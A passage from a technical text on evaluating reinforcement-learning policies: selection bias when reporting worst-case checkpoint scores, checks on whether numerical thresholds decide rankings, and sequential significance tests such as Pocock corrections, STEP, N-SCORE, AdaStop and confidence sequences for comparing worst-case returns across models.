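For worst-case scores, this bias works against the downward bias of the minimum. In the earlier example with 100 equally hard models, the lowest score averaged 87.5 instead of 100. If 20 checkpoints all have these true returns, the highest of their minimums averages about 90.9. Both averages are below the true value of 100, but a method that reports its best checkpoint scores 3.4 points higher than an equally good method that reports its last one. These calculations assume independent errors, and the scores of real checkpoints that share random numbers would differ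 less.

Running new episodes for the chosen checkpoint removes the effect of lucky episodes during selection, but not the advantage of having chosen the checkpoint on the test models. If those models are a random sample from a wider range, the checkpoint may perform better on them than across the range. The tester should therefore choose the checkpoint on one set of models and report scores on another.

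If the test models are the entire uncertainty set, the new score is a fair estimate of that policy's performance on the set. The comparison between methods is still unfair if only one method could use the set to pick its policy. Every method should have the same number of checkpoints and choose among them using the same data and selection rule.

### Checking whether a threshold decides the ranking

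A simple check is to make each threshold ten times stricter and see whether the ranking changes. For value iteration with $\gamma = 0.99$, this takes about 230 more sweeps and moves policy A's estimate from 99.02 to 99.90. A gradient search for the worst model may need far more work. For a tenfold smaller error, the guarantee in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* requires 100 times as many steps, while a later guarantee in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* requires ten times as many with constant step sizes.

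For rollouts, the tester can similarly choose a cutoff that makes the bound ten times smaller, which again takes about 230 more steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. Reporting the share of episodes that reach the time limit, separately for each policy and model, shows where the limit could affect the comparison. For training, the tester can continue every run well past its stopping point and check whether the methods' ranking changes.

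A stable result doesn't prove that the threshold is strict enough. Policy B scores zero with a cutoff at 50 steps and still scores zero at 100, but an error bound shows that the return missing at 100 steps could be as large as 110.

The tester should therefore report such bounds next to the gap between the policies. With $r_{\max} = 3$ and a cutoff at 200 steps, A's return lies between 86.6 and 126.8, and B's between 69.6 and 109.8. These ranges overlap, so the test can't rank the policies. At 800 steps, each range is only about 0.1 wide, and B is ahead by almost 10. No comparable bound exists for most neural network training or for a general search over simulator parameters. In those cases, the tester can only report the thresholds used and how much stricter thresholds changed the results.

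## Can trials be stopped as soon as one policy looks better?

If a tester runs an ordinary significance test after every batch of episodes and stops once the difference between two policies is significant, false positives become more common, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant difference. Sequential tests account for repeated checks and often need fewer trials than a test that fixes the number of trials in advance.

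### Repeated looks at the same data

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often two equally good treatments would differ significantly in at least one of several equally spaced looks at the data. The last column shows the stricter significance level to use at each look to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

| Looks | False positives, testing at 5% each time | Level per look for 5% overall |
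|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The false positive rate reaches 37% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000. It rises more slowly than it would for independent tests because each look includes the data from earlier ones. With 20 independent tests, the rate would be 64%. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. In a simulation in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, the p-value first fell below 0.05 at 42 observations and was above it again at 43.

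Pocock's correction can change a trial's conclusion. In a lymphoma trial with five looks at the data, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to the other by the last look. The p-value was below 0.05 but above the 0.0158 required by the correction, so the difference wasn't significant.

Even with a valid test, the gap observed at an early stop tends to overstate the true gap. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) describes this bias in clinical trials, along with the opposite bias in trials that continue to the end. Suppose policy A's true lead over policy B is 1, the difference between paired returns has a standard deviation of 5, and the tester checks the results after 25 and 50 pairs. At the corrected significance level, the test stops at the first check only if the observed gap is at least 2.18. It stops there with A ahead about 12% of the time,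 and in those cases A's observed lead averages 2.67. When the test continues to 50 pairs, A's final observed lead averages 0.89.

A stricter threshold stops fewer tests early but makes the exaggeration worse. If stopping required a gap of 3, only about 2% of tests would stop early, with an average lead of 3.37. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) cites the same pattern from earlier work on clinical trials. A tester who needs to know the size of the lead can estimate it from fresh episodes after stopping.

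### STEP for successes and failures

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing two policies when each trial ends in success or failure. Before starting, the tester chooses an error level and a maximum number of trials per policy, $N_{\max}$. After each pair of trials, one for each policy, the tester looks up the two success counts in a precomputed table. Depending on the entry, the tester stops and declares the new policy better, stops and declares the old one better, or continues. If neither policy has been declared better after $N_{\max}$ pairs, the test ends without a decision.

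To build these regions, STEP divides the allowed error evenly over the steps. With a 5% error level and $N_{\max} = 500$, each step adds 0.01 percentage points to the allowed error. At each step, STEP makes the stopping region as large as it can without exceeding the total error allowed so far. It checks the error over a fine grid of success rates, assuming both policies have the same rate, because false positives are most likely when the two are equally good.

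Raising the maximum number of trials, $N_{\max}$, delays the decision only slightly when the gap in success rates is large. On a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have stopped after 19 pairs of trials with $N_{\max} = 50$ and after 23 with $N_{\max} = 500$. Small gaps still take many trials. On a carrot-moving task, two sets of 100 trials had success rates of 59% and 68%, and STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if those were the true rates, even an ideal test designed for those exact rates would need about 500 trials in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

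STEP reportedly needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, it took 392 trials per policy in total, while two earlier sequential tests took 554 and 578. The advantage varied by task, and on one of the three an earlier test stopped after 125 trials, compared with 131 for STEP.

### N-SCORE for bounded scores

STEP can't use returns, which take many values. N-SCORE, which *Beyond Binary Success* introduced in March 2026, works with any score between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the new policy's mean score is no higher than the old one's. The evidence $X$ against it starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester updates it:

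$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the new policy's score, $r_0$ is the old policy's score, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the result counts. The test rejects the null hypothesis once $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, three pairs might give:

| Pair | New policy | Old policy | Multiplier | Evidence |
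|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.045 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.254 |

If the new policy then led by 0.2 every time, the evidence would pass 20 after another 30 pairs.

The tester must set $\xi$ before seeing the next result. Suppose two policies are equally good, and each pair's scores differ by 0.2 in a random direction. With $\xi = 0.5$, the multiplier is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the evidence stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the trials continue. If the tester instead chose $\xi = 1$ after each win and $\xi = 0$ after each loss, the evidence would never fall. It would pass 20 after 17 wins, or about 34 pairs, so the test would always end in a false positive.

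The tester can still adjust $\xi$ using earlier results. A larger $\xi$ makes the evidence grow faster when the new policy is ahead, but it also makes mixed results reduce the evidence more. For example, a win of 0.2 and a loss of 0.2 together multiply the evidence by 0.99 with $\xi = 0.5$ and by 0.96 with $\xi = 1$. N-SCORE sorts past scores into bins and chooses the $\xi$ that would make the logarithm of the evidence grow fastest if future scores followed the same distribution. The evidence update uses the exact scores, so a poor choice of bins can slow the test but can't make it invalid.

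*Beyond Binary Success* states its theorem as a bound on the probability that the null hypothesis is true after the test rejects it. But the proof bounds the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, which is the usual meaning of an error level.

Discounted returns suit this test because, if each reward is between 0 and 1, multiplying the returns by $1-\gamma$ gives scores in the same range. Small gaps take longer to detect when there is a wide range of possible returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a gap of 1 in return becomes a gap of 0.01 in score, and the evidence takes about 300 pairs on average to reach 20 even without noise. In the machine example under high wear, detecting the slow policy's lead would take about 460 pairs on average with the best constant $\xi$.

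The paper reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than an evaluation with a fixed number of trials. This result comes from simulated robot tasks in a study called LBM 1.0, with scores that give partial credit for unfinished tasks. The table compares the total number of trials for N-SCORE and WSR, an earlier sequential method. The last two rows use returns from MuJoCo tasks, with one policy from each named training algorithm.

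| Comparison | Planned | N-SCORE | WSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBM 1.0, simulation | 2,000 | 598 | 604 |
| LBM 1.0, real robots | 500 | 286 | 260 |
| MuJoCo, PPO and DDPG | 14,000 | 894 | 1,758 |
| MuJoCo, SAC and TD3 | 14,000 | 2,758 | 2,862 |

The percentage of trials saved depends heavily on how many were planned. The MuJoCo savings are over 80% partly because the plan called for 1,000 episodes per policy on every task, while many comparisons needed fewer than 50. In the LBM 1.0 simulation, 400 of the 598 trials went to a single task on which the test never reached a decision. N-SCORE's advantage over WSR was clearer on RoboArena, a collection of real-robot trials. N-SCORE ranked all four policies in 1,419 trials, whereas WSR used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of them.

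### AdaStop for training algorithms

The tests so far compare frozen policies. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) compares training algorithms, so each observation is the score of one training seed. The tester trains $N$ seeds of each algorithm, checks the results, and trains another $N$ if they are inconclusive, up to $K$ batches. With two algorithms, each check is a permutation test, which shuffles the algorithm labels within each batch many times and rejects equality if few shuffles produce a difference as large as the observed one. Each check uses about $\alpha/K$ of the total allowed error $\alpha$.

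With batches of five, the first ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the tester plans six batches at an overall significance level of 5%, the first check can use a level of at most 0.83%, so only the most extreme of the 126 splits counts as significant. AdaStop can therefore stop after one batch only if all five scores from one algorithm are higher than all five from the other.

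Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on published HalfCheetah scores for SAC and TD3. With up to five batches of four seeds, it detected the difference in 82% of repetitions and used about 12 seeds per algorithm on average. Fixed-size tests needed 15 seeds for 80% power. AdaStop works badly with very small batches. With two batches of two seeds, it detected the difference in only 0.5% of repetitions.

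The 5% error limit is exact only for the hypothesis that both algorithms have the same distribution of scores. For the hypothesis that their mean scores are equal, it holds only as the number of seeds becomes large. In simulations with up to 25 seeds per algorithm, the test wrongly rejected equal means up to about 10% of the time when one algorithm's scores fell into two equal groups. The rate reached 20% when one algorithm usually scored slightly lower but occasionally much higher. Mathieu and colleagues recommend planning for at least 30 seeds per algorithm, although the test may stop sooner.

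To compare robustness, the tester can score each policy by its worst-case return over a fixed list of models. AdaStop then compares the distributions of these scores, but it doesn't remove the bias from taking the minimum of noisy estimates.

### Testing whether a policy reaches a required return

Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether one policy's return is above a required value $c$. Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, designed a sequential test for this question when the transition model is unknown but the tester can sample next states from any state and action. The test considers every model $q$ that would give the opposite answer to the current estimate $\hat P$. It stops when all of them fit the data badly enough:

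$$\min_q \sum_{s,a} N(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s,a)\right) \ge \beta$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of samples for each state and action, and $\beta$ depends on the allowed error $\delta$ and grows slowly with the number of samples.

This minimum is hard to compute directly, so Ariu and colleagues instead look for the lowest return among models within the KL budget (or the highest, if the estimated return is below $c$). This is the adversary's decision problem from exact worst-case evaluation, with one budget for the whole transition table. A policy therefore passes when even the worst model still consistent with the data gives a return above $c$.

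Suppose a tester knows the repair probability and wants to know whether the fast machine's return under low wear is above 8. The return is above 8 if the machine breaks with probability less than about 0.153, and the true probability is 0.1. For a 5% chance of error, the theoretical minimum for very small $\delta$ suggests about 250 samples. The stopping rule needs about 900, because $\beta$ includes an allowance for checking after every sample.

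Ariu and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples approaches the minimum as $\delta$ goes to zero, provided that the tester samples the states and actions in fixed proportions. In experiments with two to five states, the test needed fewer samples than a method adapted from a related problem. The experiments used a faster solver that lacks the theoretical guarantee. The solver with the guarantee tries many ways of splitting the KL budget, and the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs.

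### Comparing policies over several models

To compare two policies by their average return across models, the tester can draw a new model at random for each pair of trials and run both policies in it. The expected difference in return within each pair then equals the difference between the two averages, so N-SCORE applies directly.

*Beyond Binary Success* warns that running both policies in the same environment can make their scores dependent and raise the error rate. This dependence doesn't raise N-SCORE's error rate, because the expected multiplier depends only on the difference between the mean scores. N-SCORE needs only successive pairs to be independent. STEP does need the scores within each pair to be independent, because it assumes this when calculating the probabilities of the success counts.

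Going through the models in a fixed order can make N-SCORE invalid. Suppose policy A leads by 0.2 in half the models and trails by 0.2 in the rest. If the tester starts with the models that favor A and uses $\xi = 0.5$, the evidence passes 20 after 32 pairs, although the two policies have equal averages across all the models.

To show that A is better under every model on a list, a tester runs a separate test for each model, and all of them must reject the null hypothesis. The tests need no correction for the number of models, because if the claim is false, A isn't better in at least one model, and the test for that model has at most a 5% chance of rejecting. Snyder and colleagues applied a correction in their three-task comparison, testing each task at 1% and reporting an overall error of 3%. By this argument, the overall error was at most 1%.

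### A sequential test for the worst case

If A is better under every model on the list, it also has the higher worst-case return. But A can have the better worst case without being better everywhere. Suppose ten models give these returns, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 |

A has the better worst case, 6 to 5, although B is better in model 1. A's worst case occurs in model 1 and B's in model 2, but the tester doesn't know this in advance.

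Confidence sequences offer a simple solution. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that all contain the true mean with a stated probability. The tester can therefore stop at any time without invalidating them. One way to construct such a sequence is to plan $K$ looks and make Hoeffding's interval wide enough for all of them. With $m$ models, two policies and returns within a range of width $R$, the interval after $n$ episodes in a model extends this far on each side of the mean:

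$$w = R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4mK/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

All the intervals for both policies are then correct at every look with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The test works as follows:

1. Run both policies in every remaining model until the next look, then update the intervals.
2. For each policy, drop any model whose lower limit is above that policy's lowest upper limit, as in the earlier adaptive test.
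3. Declare that A has the better worst case if A's lowest lower limit is above B's lowest upper limit, or the reverse for B.
4. Otherwise continue, and report no decision if the last look is inconclusive.

For the ten models above, suppose the tester plans ten looks, 250 episodes apart, with an error level of 5%. If the observed means equal the true returns, the tester can drop B's nine better models after 250 episodes each and A's after 500 each. The test reaches a decision when each policy has run 2,000 episodes in its worst model. This takes 10,750 episodes in total, compared with 40,000 if the tester had kept every model. If the tester had known both worst models and fixed the number of episodes in advance, about 1,750 would have been enough. Looking early and searching for the worst models therefore require about six times as many episodes in this example.

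Increasing the list from ten models to 1,000 raises the number of episodes per model needed for a given interval width by only 51%. But the tester still has to run every model until the first look, which would take 500,000 episodes for the two policies.

Two changes can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the tester only wants to know whether A is better, A's lower limits don't need a correction for the number of models, for the same reason as in the earlier bounds on a minimum. The tester can also split the allowed error equally between A's lower limits and B's upper limits, which reduces the episodes needed in each worst model from about 1,800 to 1,420, ignoring the spacing between looks.

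The other change is to use WSR, which adapts to the variance of the returns. For each possible value of the mean, WSR keeps a running measure of the evidence against it, much like N-SCORE's, and rules out the value when that measure reaches a threshold. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the 10-point scale, WSR could eventually need around a tenth as many episodes as Hoeffding's interval.

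The decision applies only to the models on the list, because A's lower limit doesn't cover untested ones.
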